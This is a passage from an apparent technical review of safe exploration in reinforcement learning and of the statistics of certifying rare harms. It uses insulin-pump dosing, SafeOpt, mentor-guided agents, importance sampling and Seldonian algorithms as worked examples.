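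An engineer can save computing time by limiting how many steps ahead the shield looks. This also makes the shield less restrictive, but it can miss delayed harm. In the task with two roads, which each take 100 steps, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead had no effect, and 40.1% of runs were still unsafe. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, no runs were unsafe. In the gravity task, the results changed more gradually as the shield looked further ahead.

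| Steps the shield looks ahead | Unsafe runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

Extending the lookahead from 100 to 200 steps prevented about 25 unsafe runs per 1,000 and reduced the agent's remaining reward by 85%.

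## Can an agent learn to avoid harm without causing it?

A shield can block a dangerous dose only if its model identifies the dose as dangerous. That information has to come from a source other than a harmful trial, and methods of safe exploration differ mainly in which source they use.

### Heaven or hell

Suppose a patient's current insulin setting averages 98 points a day and is known to be safe. A new setting might average 100 points, or it might cause permanent injury on the first night. If the pump knows nothing else about the new setting, it faces a dilemma:

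1. Only a trial can reveal which kind of setting it is.
2. If the pump tries it, the patient may suffer an injury that no later success can make up for.
3. If the pump never tries it, the patient may miss a better treatment, and nobody will ever know.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the dilemma to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If it picks action 1 with probability p, its chance of permanently low reward is 1 − p when action 1 is the good one and p when action 2 is. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no way of choosing works well in both cases.

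Most theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for example because it periodically starts again. Plaut and colleagues point out that some definitions of success also avoid the problem. If the agent only has to do as well as possible from its present position, it counts as successful even when it is permanently trapped where every action is equally bad.

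### An agent that tries everything

Even this lenient standard can be dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that meet it in the long run. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability one.

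The theorem assumes that the true environment has no heaven, meaning that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum. Any event you care to name then either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent, with probability one. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated". The proof has four steps:

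1. Suppose that the agent tries some sequence of actions only five times, although the opportunity keeps recurring.
2. A computer could simulate another environment that has behaved identically so far, but in which a sixth attempt brings maximum reward forever.
3. An agent that never makes the sixth attempt would fall short in that environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An agent that is must try every such sequence infinitely often.
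4. If one of these sequences destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

With ε = 1 in 1,000, for example, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000.

The theorem does not show how soon the destruction comes. Inaccessibility may also be harmless or even desirable. If a pump's hardware caps the dose, a massive overdose is inaccessible from the start, but the pump is not incapacitated in the ordinary sense. The most important condition is that the agent must do well in every computable environment, including one in which the sixth overdose cures diabetes. The proof does not apply if the designer can rule out such environments.

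An agent can also accept that it may never find the best action. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take half a point at every step or try an alternative, which either yields a full point from some unknown time onwards or never yields anything. The agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, an immediate trial raises its expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But after a failed trial at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of 102/103 to the alternative never yielding anything. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent reasonably stops exploring. How much danger such an agent accepts depends on its initial beliefs, so the designer still has to supply knowledge.

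### Substitutes for dangerous trials

The table lists the main kinds of knowledge that can replace a dangerous trial.

| What the designer has | What the learner may try | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A few safe actions, and a limit on how sharply results change between similar actions | Actions close to those already shown to be safe | Results change more sharply than assumed |
| Knowledge of which steps the agent can undo | Steps from which it can probably return | The agent can return, but only after doing harm |
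| A policy known to be well within the safety limit | Small or occasional departures from it | The policy is less safe than its record suggests |
| A model with reliable error bounds, and a safe starting policy | Policies that are safe under every plausible model | The truth lies outside the error bounds |
| A mentor | Whatever the mentor does in unfamiliar situations | The mentor makes a mistake or is unavailable |

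Many methods combine several of these. A shield used during training also relies on such knowledge, usually in the form of a model.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor can show the learner what to do before it makes a dangerous mistake, but constant supervision takes a lot of the mentor's time. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study whether an agent can stay safe while asking for help less and less often. In each of a series of situations, their agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through the whole series without a catastrophe.

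Their main assumption, local generalisation, is that advice carries over between similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

Using advice from a nearby situation therefore adds little risk. But Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption does not guarantee safety if the proportion of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to zero as the series grows. In the worst case, the agent's probability of causing a catastrophe then approaches 1, even if the mentor never causes one.

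The proof places the situations along a line and divides the line into short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer the right action in one section from the right actions in others. With a million situations, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess there, and it chooses the wrong action about 450,000 times. The average risk of a wrong action is 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of escaping catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

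The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern its policies can produce, and situations must not concentrate too heavily in a few places. (A stricter condition on the class allows any sequence of situations.) In the 2025 paper, the agent then works as follows:

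1. A learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The agent finds the most similar situation in which the mentor showed it that action after it asked about something unfamiliar.
3. If that situation is close enough, the agent follows the prediction. Otherwise, it asks.
4. It also asks at random now and then, to improve the predictions.

The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong actions, and the similarity check limits the danger of each one. Suppose n numbers describe a situation and the series has T steps. Apart from logarithmic and other factors, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the number of questions it asks is proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps and n = 2, these expressions give a risk of a tenth of L and 100,000 questions, or one for every ten steps. With n = 10, the agent would ask on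 more than half of all steps. A pump that acts every five minutes would take nine and a half years to complete a million steps.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that such an agent earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor, even when mistakes are irreversible and the agent never restarts. An irreversible mistake can lose the agent at most one point of reward per remaining step, so the average loss stays small if the total probability of such mistakes is small. They acknowledge that the agent must measure similarity exactly, observe its situation fully and know the class of policies in advance. For an insulin pump, for example, two evenings with the same glucose reading are not similar if the patient exercised before one of them.

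Both guarantees compare the agent with the mentor. If the mentor causes harm on 1 day in 1,000, the agent may do so too. Cohen and colleagues propose an idealised agent, Mentee, which is more likely to hand control to its mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor and stops asking for help. Cohen and colleagues consider it better for the mentor to block dangerous actions directly if it can recognise them. But a machine might propose a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions that a human would never take but would also fail to recognise as dangerous. In that case, learning from what the mentor does can be safer than relying on a veto.

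### Returning to safety

In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed that an agent should explore only where it can probably get back to its starting state, given what it believes about the environment. A robot could inspect a room if it can reopen the door, but should stay out of a pit. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) tried to learn from recorded runs which steps are reversible. If one state always comes before another, the step between them may be irreversible. Plaut and colleagues note that this method has no formal performance guarantee.

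Reversibility is a better safety test for the robot than for the insulin pump. After a severe low, a patient may be back in the same state the next morning, so a test that only requires a return to the earlier state could permit the dose that caused the low. Requiring the patient to return to that state immediately would forbid every dose, because the pump can't remove insulin. The designer therefore has to exclude harmful states separately and decide how long the return to an earlier state may take.

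A known safe policy can support exploration in a different way. Plaut and colleagues cite two methods, from 2021 and 2024, that keep an agent within safety limits it does not know at the start. Both require periodic resets, observations of the safety costs, and a policy that satisfies the limits by a margin.

A simple calculation shows why the spare room matters. Suppose the limit is harm on 1 day in 1,000, and the known policy causes harm on 1 day in 10,000. A new policy might cause harm every time. If the pump tries the new policy on a random fraction q of days, the limit holds in the worst case when

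(1 − q) × 0.0001 + q × 1 ≤ 0.001.

The largest permitted q is about 0.0009, or one day in 1,111. Average harm then stays within the limit whatever the new policy does, but the new policy could still be certain to harm the patient who gets it on that one day. If the known policy had already used up the whole allowance, the pump could not try any new policy.

### One step of SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a few safe actions and gradually adds others. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each action's result and gives a standard deviation for that prediction. The standard deviation grows with distance from the actions already tried.

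Suppose a doctor wants to adjust a bedtime insulin dose, and the patient's lowest glucose overnight must stay at or above 70 mg/dL. The patient takes 10 units on the first night, and the lowest reading is 110. Before that night, the model predicted a lowest reading of 100 for every dose, with a standard deviation of 20. It also assumes that results for doses x units apart have a correlation of

ρ = e^(−x²/8).

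If readings contain no measurement error, the prediction for another dose is now 100 + 10ρ, with a standard deviation of 20√(1 − ρ²). For 12 units, ρ is 0.607, so the prediction is 106 and the standard deviation is 15.9. The range within two standard deviations of the prediction is 74 to 138. Its lower end is above 70, so 12 units counts as safe. For 13 units, the range starts at 65, so the patient may not try it yet.

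*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes how SafeOpt chooses the next trial. SafeOpt considers safe actions that might beat the best result so far and safe actions that might expand the safe set, then picks the one with the most uncertain result. Here that action is 12 units. Suppose the lowest reading is 96. The model then updates its ranges.

| Dose | Range after the first night | Range after the second night |
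|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 110 (measured) | 110 (measured) |
| 11 units | 90 to 128 | 96 to 110 |
| 12 units | 74 to 138 | 96 (measured) |
| 13 units | 65 to 141 | 77 to 108 |
| 14 units | 62 to 141 | 63 to 123 |

The safe set now includes 13 units, although nobody has tried that dose, and still excludes 14 units. The example uses ranges of two standard deviations for simplicity. The formal guarantees need ranges wide enough to contain the true values for all actions and all trials at once, with high probability.

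Some later methods separate these tasks. The algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) first takes random actions from the initial safe set for a fixed number of rounds. It then chooses the action in the enlarged safe set with the highest plausible reward.

SafeOpt can miss the best action even if every assumption holds, because it only finds the best action connected to the initial safe set, as *GoSafe* (2021) explains. Suppose that a small dose after dinner and a large dose before dinner are both safe, but every combination in between is dangerous. SafeOpt can't get from one to the other. GoSafe explores beyond the dangerous combinations by relying on a backup controller that takes over before a failure. This helps less with a pump, because the dose is already in the body by the time the controller takes over.

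The basic method also treats each trial as separate. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) attributes SafeOpt's simplicity and strong guarantees to its setting, where decisions do not change the system's state. If insulin from one night is still active the next, the same dose may no longer be safe.

### When the response is less smooth than assumed

The correlation formula in the example determines how much a good result at one dose counts as evidence about another. Suppose this patient's response actually varies twice as sharply with dose as the formula assumes, so the correct correlation is e^(−x²/2). After the first night, the range for 12 units should run from 62 to 141, and the patient should not try that dose.

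Under the mistaken model, the predicted range is 74 to 138, so the algorithm approves the trial. If the true result is 65, the patient falls below the limit on the first new trial, even though the algorithm has followed its rules exactly. The first night's reading could not have revealed the mistake, because both models assigned the same probability to a reading of 110 at 10 units. The second night's reading would be evidence of the mistake, but the harm would already have happened.

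More trials near 10 units might safely expose the error if the response there is as irregular as it is further away. They would not reveal a sharp drop beyond 11 units if the response is smooth up to that point. The designer therefore has to justify the smoothness assumption with knowledge of physiology or data from elsewhere, such as patient records.

### Planning for every plausible model

SafeOpt works best with a few adjustable numbers, such as a dose and its timing. More recent methods learn how the whole system responds to each action, so they can evaluate untried policies. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines such a model with pessimistic planning. Like a robust shield, it assumes the worst model that fits the data so far. The agent may use a policy only if the policy's expected cost under that model is within the limit.

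Data from safe policies rule out some of the models, which can let the agent use more policies. ActSafe first collects such data by choosing safe policies that take the system where the model's predictions are most uncertain. After a fixed number of runs, it switches to maximising reward.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) check policies against a finite number of randomly drawn models, because finding the worst of all plausible models is usually impractical. They tighten the cost limit slightly in case none of the drawn models exactly matches the true one. Their agent maximises reward from the start, but each run must also be informative enough. Exploration ends once no safe policy meets that requirement.

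Both papers prove that, with high probability, every policy used during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit. Both also prove that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy after finitely many runs, among the policies it can reach through safe expansion. The proofs rely on three main assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a bell curve with a known spread.
- The system's response is smooth, with a known bound on its irregularity.
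- The agent starts with at least one safe policy. For Vignola and colleagues, this policy must have some margin under every model initially considered possible.

A limit on expected cost is the weakest of these guarantees. With a limit of 0.001 severe episodes a day, for example, the agent could use the brisk policy from the first day of training. Vignola and colleagues do not cover limits that apply in every state, which they leave for future work.

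The theoretical requirements can also be far from practical. In ActSafe's theorem, the sufficient number of runs includes a factor of T⁶, where T is the number of steps in a run. For 24 hourly doses, that factor alone is 191 million. Vignola and colleagues need enough random models to ensure that at least one is within a distance ζ of the true response everywhere. For k state variables and a failure probability δ, the number is

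M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−k(B²/2 + φ))),

where B is the bound on irregularity and φ measures how unlikely a random model is to come that close. With δ = 5%, B = 2 and φ = 3, one state variable requires 444 models and four require about 1.5 billion. Their experiments with Gaussian processes used 30, and they found that far fewer models than the theorem requires were enough in practice.

In those experiments, the agents learned to swing up a pendulum, either on its own or on a moving cart. ActSafe explored for ten runs in each task and incurred no safety costs. Without pessimism, it reached a higher reward but was unsafe. The 2026 method also stayed within the limit throughout training in its main tests, each with five random seeds, while a version that relied on the average model did not. In a separate comparison of three ways to draw the models, one led to small violations on the cart task.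 The main tests used a quicker way of drawing models that the theorem does not cover, and enforced the limit with a fixed penalty.

For larger problems, both papers replace the Gaussian process with neural networks, which lack the formal guarantee. When ActSafe learned from camera images, violations did not count during the agent's first 200,000 steps. After that, the agent violated the limits much less than the methods it was compared with, but still did sometimes. In three harder navigation tasks, it violated them only once.

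Vignola and colleagues also tested a remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal without hitting tyres. It began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, then learned over 75 runs, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times. The average energy lost in collisions stayed within the limit throughout, but the limit deliberately allowed light contact with the tyres.

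### Learning from a limited number of accidents

If the designer has no safe starting point, model or mentor, the agent can still limit the harm it does. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that chooses among several machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. The agent keeps trying machines and discards each one the first time it causes damage. It never discards a safe machine, and it eventually finds all the unsafe ones.

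If a machine causes damage with probability μ on each use, the agent uses it 1/μ times on average before discarding it. The expected number of times the agent uses unsafe machines, which Castellano and colleagues call its exposure, is therefore at most the sum of 1/μ over those machines, however long the agent continues.

Suppose a pump has ten settings, three of which cause severe hypoglycaemia, with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 per day. The pump discards each harmful setting after the first episode it causes, so the patient suffers exactly three episodes before all three are gone. The expected exposure to harmful settings is at most 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 days. If the pump picks at random among the remaining settings each day, the paper's bound on the expected time to find all three is about 12,700 days, or 35 years. Most of that time is spent finding the 1-in-1,000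 setting.

This guarantee differs from safe exploration because the learner identifies an unsafe setting by causing an episode with it. Castellano and colleagues state that unsafe events during training are unavoidable in their approach because the agent has no model. They extend the method to MDPs, where an action may cause damage only after a delay, and show that the agent can identify the unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps. If the designer tolerates a small risk, the agent must observe more harm, because a single accident no longer proves that a machine is unacceptable.

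The method also assumes the agent can continue after an accident. If the first severe episode kills the patient, nothing the pump learns afterward can help that patient. Sharing the trials among many patients would save time if the settings affect everyone alike, but it could increase the harm. If 10,000 patients were divided evenly among the ten settings on the same day, about 111 would have a severe episode before anyone could withdraw the three unsafe settings.

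## How much testing shows that a harm is rare?

If a pump causes severe hypoglycaemia on 1 day in 10,000, there is still about a 37% chance that 10,000 independent days will pass without an episode. A learner trained on those days would have no episodes to learn from, and an engineer who tested the pump over them would not detect the problem.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found the same problem in a simulated humanoid robot that had to stand without falling. They trained five agents for just under 300,000 episodes each, and the median agent then fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing that agent for as many episodes as it was trained would produce no falls about 7% of the time, and testing it for a tenth as many would produce none 76% of the time.

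### The rule of three

After n clean runs, the usual 95% bound excludes any risk that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining risk, p, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The patient who wants a yearly risk under 1% needs a daily risk under about 1 in 36,000. To show that, the pump would need about 109,000 clean days, or nearly 300 years.

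The 95% means that a policy whose risk exceeds the limit passes the test at most 5% of the time. This differs from the probability that a policy is safe once it has passed, which also depends on how many unsafe policies engineers submit.

A safe policy can still fail a test that allows no harmful episodes. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, a policy ten times safer than required has a 26% chance of at least one harmful episode in 300,000 runs. An engineer can plan a test that allows one, but it needs about 474,000 runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version of this bound, which works for any number of harmful episodes.

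### Measuring a risk takes longer than bounding it

When a tester estimates a small failure probability p by counting failures in n runs, the relative error is about 1/√(pn). The same formula applies to tail estimates during training, which is why they are unstable. Since pn is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. That means 100,000 runs at a risk of 1 in 1,000, and 10 million at 1 in 100,000. Fitting a curve to the tail may take fewer runs, but only if the unseen failures follow the same pattern as the seen ones.

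*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a baseline learned controller for the Go2, a four-legged robot, failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. On average, one failure took about 2,800 runs and 100 failures took about 280,000. At that rate, 50 trials on a physical robot would have less than a 2% chance of producing a failure.

Choosing between policies is just as hard. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at even intervals during training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the results gave no reason to prefer any one of those to another.

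### Related runs and altered policies

All these figures assume independent runs. Suppose an engineer collects 300,000 days of data by following 300 patients for 1,000 days each. In an extreme case, one patient in 1,000 has an episode every day and the others never do. A group of 300 has a 74% chance of including no such patient, so the test would probably come out clean even though the average daily risk, 1 in 1,000, is a hundred times the permitted level. When the danger depends on the patient, the sample size is 300, and the rule of three shows only that fewer than 1% of patients are vulnerable.

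Most cases lie in between. If each patient contributes m days, and any two days from the same patient have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated risk is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as with independent days. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, that factor is about 11, so the 300,000 days give as much information as about 27,000 independent days. Following more patients for less time each helps, unless the harm takes months to develop. Simulated runs can also share a flaw. If the simulator leaves out exercise, no number of runs will show what the pump does after a long walk.

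A test result also applies only to the policy that the engineer tested. Uesato and colleagues measured their 50 versions over 160,000 episodes each and found that reliability did not rise steadily with training, and that the last version was not reliable. A pump that keeps learning after its test may therefore become more dangerous than the test indicated. The engineer can apply the old result to the new policy only if she can limit how much their behavior differs. If the two policies would act differently in at most one run in a million, their risks differ by at most one in a million.

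Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If an engineer tests 20 versions, each slightly over the limit and each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 tests solves this, but each version then needs 6/p clean runs instead of 3/p. Each version also needs new runs, because repeating the runs that exposed a fault shows only that the repair works on those runs.

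### Importance sampling

In simulation, a tester can make dangerous situations more common and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If a situation x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the test, each harmful run counts as

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

instead of 1. The estimated risk is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a pump causes severe lows only on days when the patient both exercises and skips lunch. Such days make up 1 in 1,000, and the patient has a severe low on a tenth of them, so the overall risk is 1 in 10,000 per day. An ordinary simulation needs a million days to estimate this risk to within 10%. A tester who suspects the cause can instead simulate 2,000 days and make half of them exercise-and-no-lunch days. The tester weights each of these by its real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.001/0.5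 = 0.002. About 100 of them include a severe low, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The relative error is again about 10%, with 500 times fewer simulated days.

Now suppose that a sensor fault the tester has not thought of also causes an episode on 1 ordinary day in 5,000, which raises the true risk to 3 in 10,000. There is an 82% chance that the fault occurs on none of the 1,000 ordinary days in the test, and the estimate then stays near 1 in 10,000. If the fault occurs once, that day has a weight of almost 2, and the estimate jumps to 11 in 10,000. The method is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true risk over many repetitions, but almost any single estimate is badly wrong. If the tester simulated no ordinary days, the average would be wrong too.

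Automated methods can make the same mistake. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a problem with three separate failure regions, where methods that adapt their sampling as they go easily miss the third and give a biased estimate. Control variates avoid this bias by keeping the ordinary runs and subtracting a correction that averages zero. According to *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026), the estimate then stays unbiased no matter how poor the model behind the correction is.

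Dietrich and colleagues use importance sampling to certify an upper bound. They first search for a region where failures seem likely. They then draw a share α of the starting conditions from that region and the rest from the ordinary distribution, which keeps every weight at or below W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β,

true risk ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and N is the number of runs. They tested this on a simulated drone with a conventional, hand-designed controller. A million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, against 1.43% from plain counting and a true value of about 1.37%. The bound holds even though the region they had found did not include every failure.

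That failure was fairly common. For rare harm, the last term of the formula is the largest. With β = 5% and α = 15%, it is about 10/N even when every run is clean, more than three times the rule-of-three bound. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about a million runs instead of 300,000. A sharper formula could narrow the gap, but clean runs from a suspected region are no evidence about harm elsewhere. Importance sampling is therefore efficient for measuring a risk whose causes the tester knows, but it is poor at ruling out causes nobody has thought of.

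Weights vary more over long runs, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at its steps. If the weight at each of a pump's 288 daily steps is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, then by a common rule of thumb, 80,000 simulated days give about as much information as one ordinary day. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a method that reduces this problem by choosing each disturbance according to the system's current state. On a simulated pendulum with a rule-based controller, the method learned to push in the direction the pendulum was already leaning. It found failures on both sides, while 200 ordinary runs produced none.

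### Searching for failures

A tester who only wants to know whether a policy can fail needs far fewer runs. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide examples, so the network learned from earlier versions of the same agents, which failed more often. The method then draws many starting conditions at random (10,000 for the humanoid) and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.

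To estimate the risk, the method instead accepts each random starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, then weights the results. The table gives the number of episodes each approach needed, including for a simulated racing car that had to avoid the walls. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
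|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, racing car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the risk to within a factor of 3, racing car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the risk to within a factor of 3, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The estimates were within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. Estimating how often failures occur saves less testing than searching for one, because the tester has to sample every kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first.

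A search for failures cannot show how often they occur. A fall after 33 episodes proves that the robot can fall, but each of those episodes started from the worst of 10,000 positions. A search that finds no failures proves even less. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This found no failures in one humanoid agent, which had learned to cope with all of those conditions but still fell from others.

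The risk estimates are more informative, but they depend on the final agent failing in much the same way as its weaker predecessors. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that a limited number of samples will often underestimate the risk when the network rates a dangerous condition as safe. They could check the humanoid estimates only by running 20 million random episodes, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

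### Accelerated driving tests

For self-driving cars, the danger often comes from what other drivers do partway through a journey. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated background cars to make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments and otherwise drive as people do in recorded traffic. The test then weights each crash by how likely the same manoeuvres would be in ordinary traffic.

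The rarity of crashes also made these adversaries hard to train. In a preliminary task, a standard algorithm that earned 20 points per crash made no progress when trained on all the data. It succeeded once Feng and colleagues discarded the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was near.

In one simulation, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. With ordinary traffic, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests. Feng and colleagues wanted a 90% confidence interval that stayed within 30% of the estimate on either side. By the relative-error formula, that takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million tests. With the trained traffic, the car crashed about once in 310 tests, and reaching that precision took 91,000 tests on average. They also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20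 million for ordinary traffic.

These savings depend entirely on the weights. In one version of the training, the background cars learned from data generated by their own latest behaviour, which led to an underestimate of the crash rate. A correct version gives an estimate with a confidence interval, but only for the traffic in the model. Feng and colleagues varied the shape of the road and the movements of other vehicles but not the weather, so none of the 156 tests would reveal a fault that causes crashes only in fog.

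### Learning algorithms with a built-in safety test

A learning algorithm can include a statistical test and refuse to return a policy that fails it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a measure of harm g, which is positive when a policy is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

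P(g(policy returned) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

This probability is over the data the algorithm happens to receive. With δ = 5%, at most one data set in 20 may lead it to return an unacceptable policy. The formula does not limit how often that policy causes harm.

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a promising policy and the other to test it, so that the choice doesn't bias the test. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the user keeps the existing policy.

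Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on insulin doses before meals, using one simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. The dose followed a standard formula:

dose = (glucose − target)/CF + carbohydrate/CR.

CF and CR are settings that doctors adjust for each patient. The starting policy drew new settings every day from a range that included some dangerous values. The algorithm considered 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original, and estimated the harm in each from the days when the settings fell inside it. Because the 27 ranges were fixed in advance, the algorithm tested them all on the same data and divided the 5% error among the tests.

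Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment 200 times with different random data. A comparison algorithm without the safety test often chose settings that increased low blood glucose, even though its reward penalised low glucose. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such settings. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data and always did with about five months. By the rule of three, 200 trials without an error put its true error rate for a given amount of data below about 1.5%, within the 5% limit. In a separate experiment, the researchers required it not to increase the time spent with high glucose. No candidate could meet that condition and still improve the return, so the algorithm correctly produced no solution in every trial.

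However, the algorithm tested an average. It scored each minute with glucose g below 108 mg/dL as (108 − g)²/1,623 and compared the new policy's expected daily score with the starting policy's. A minute at 54 mg/dL counts as much as nine minutes at 90 mg/dL. A new policy could therefore spare the patient one minute a day at 90 mg/dL, add an hour at 40 mg/dL every 860 days, and still have a slightly better expected score.

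The user can instead score a day as 1 if it includes a severe episode and 0 otherwise, which turns the average into a probability. But the insulin experiment used Student's t-test, which assumes that averages roughly follow a bell curve, so Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm only "quasi-Seldonian". The assumption is reasonable for a score that varies every day but fails for rare events. As with the Cantelli test, every candidate passes if the data contain no severe episodes. If the starting settings cause a severe episode on 1 day in 1,000, about 84% of 180-day data sets will contain none.

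Hoeffding's inequality, which Thomas and colleagues suggest for a strict guarantee, does not have this flaw. But it would take about 1.5 million days without harm to show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, while a direct count under the rule of three would take 3,000.

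## How well do these methods protect patients?

Researchers have built insulin controllers with penalties, limits on average harm, dose caps and shields, and have tested most of them in simulators or against old hospital records. They usually report averages, such as "time in range", the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. These averages are weak evidence about severe hypoglycaemia. Several systems are also trained on a reward that gives mild and life-threatening hypoglycaemia the same score.

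### How published rewards score a low

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained a model called GLUCOSE to recommend hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. Its base reward is highest, at 0.2, for readings between 140 and 180 mg/dL. It falls to −1 at 70 and at 220, and stays at −1 beyond those points. A reading of 40 is therefore penalized no more than one of 69 or 220.

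Under this scoring, a few hours of better control can offset a severe low. An hour at 210 mg/dL scores −0.7, and bringing four such hours down to 160 gains 3.6 points, exactly what is lost when three hours fall from 160 to 40. The model also discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.67 an hour, which Desman and colleagues chose to keep it responsive to fast changes in glucose. As a result, a low that comes six hours after a dose keeps only 9% of its weight.

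GLUCOSE estimates the whole distribution of returns, and Desman and colleagues argue that this helps with rare events such as hypoglycaemia. But the rewards do not distinguish a glucose level of 69 mg/dL from one of 40 mg/dL, so a distribution of them cannot either. The paper also does not describe using a tail measure, such as CVaR, to choose doses.

*Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* (Deng, Arao and colleagues, 2026) uses a much steeper drop in reward. The controller loses at most 0.25 points for a blood glucose reading between 80 and 180, and 10 points for any other reading. This gives it a strong incentive to stay in range, but the penalty is the same at 181 as at 40.

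*A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that peaks at 1 when glucose is 112.5, is halved outside the range of 70 to 180, and is zero under 50. A reading of 60 therefore receives 0.43, and a reading of 181 receives 0.46. The simulator takes a step every three minutes, so an hour under 50 lowers the day's total by at most 20 of 480 possible points.

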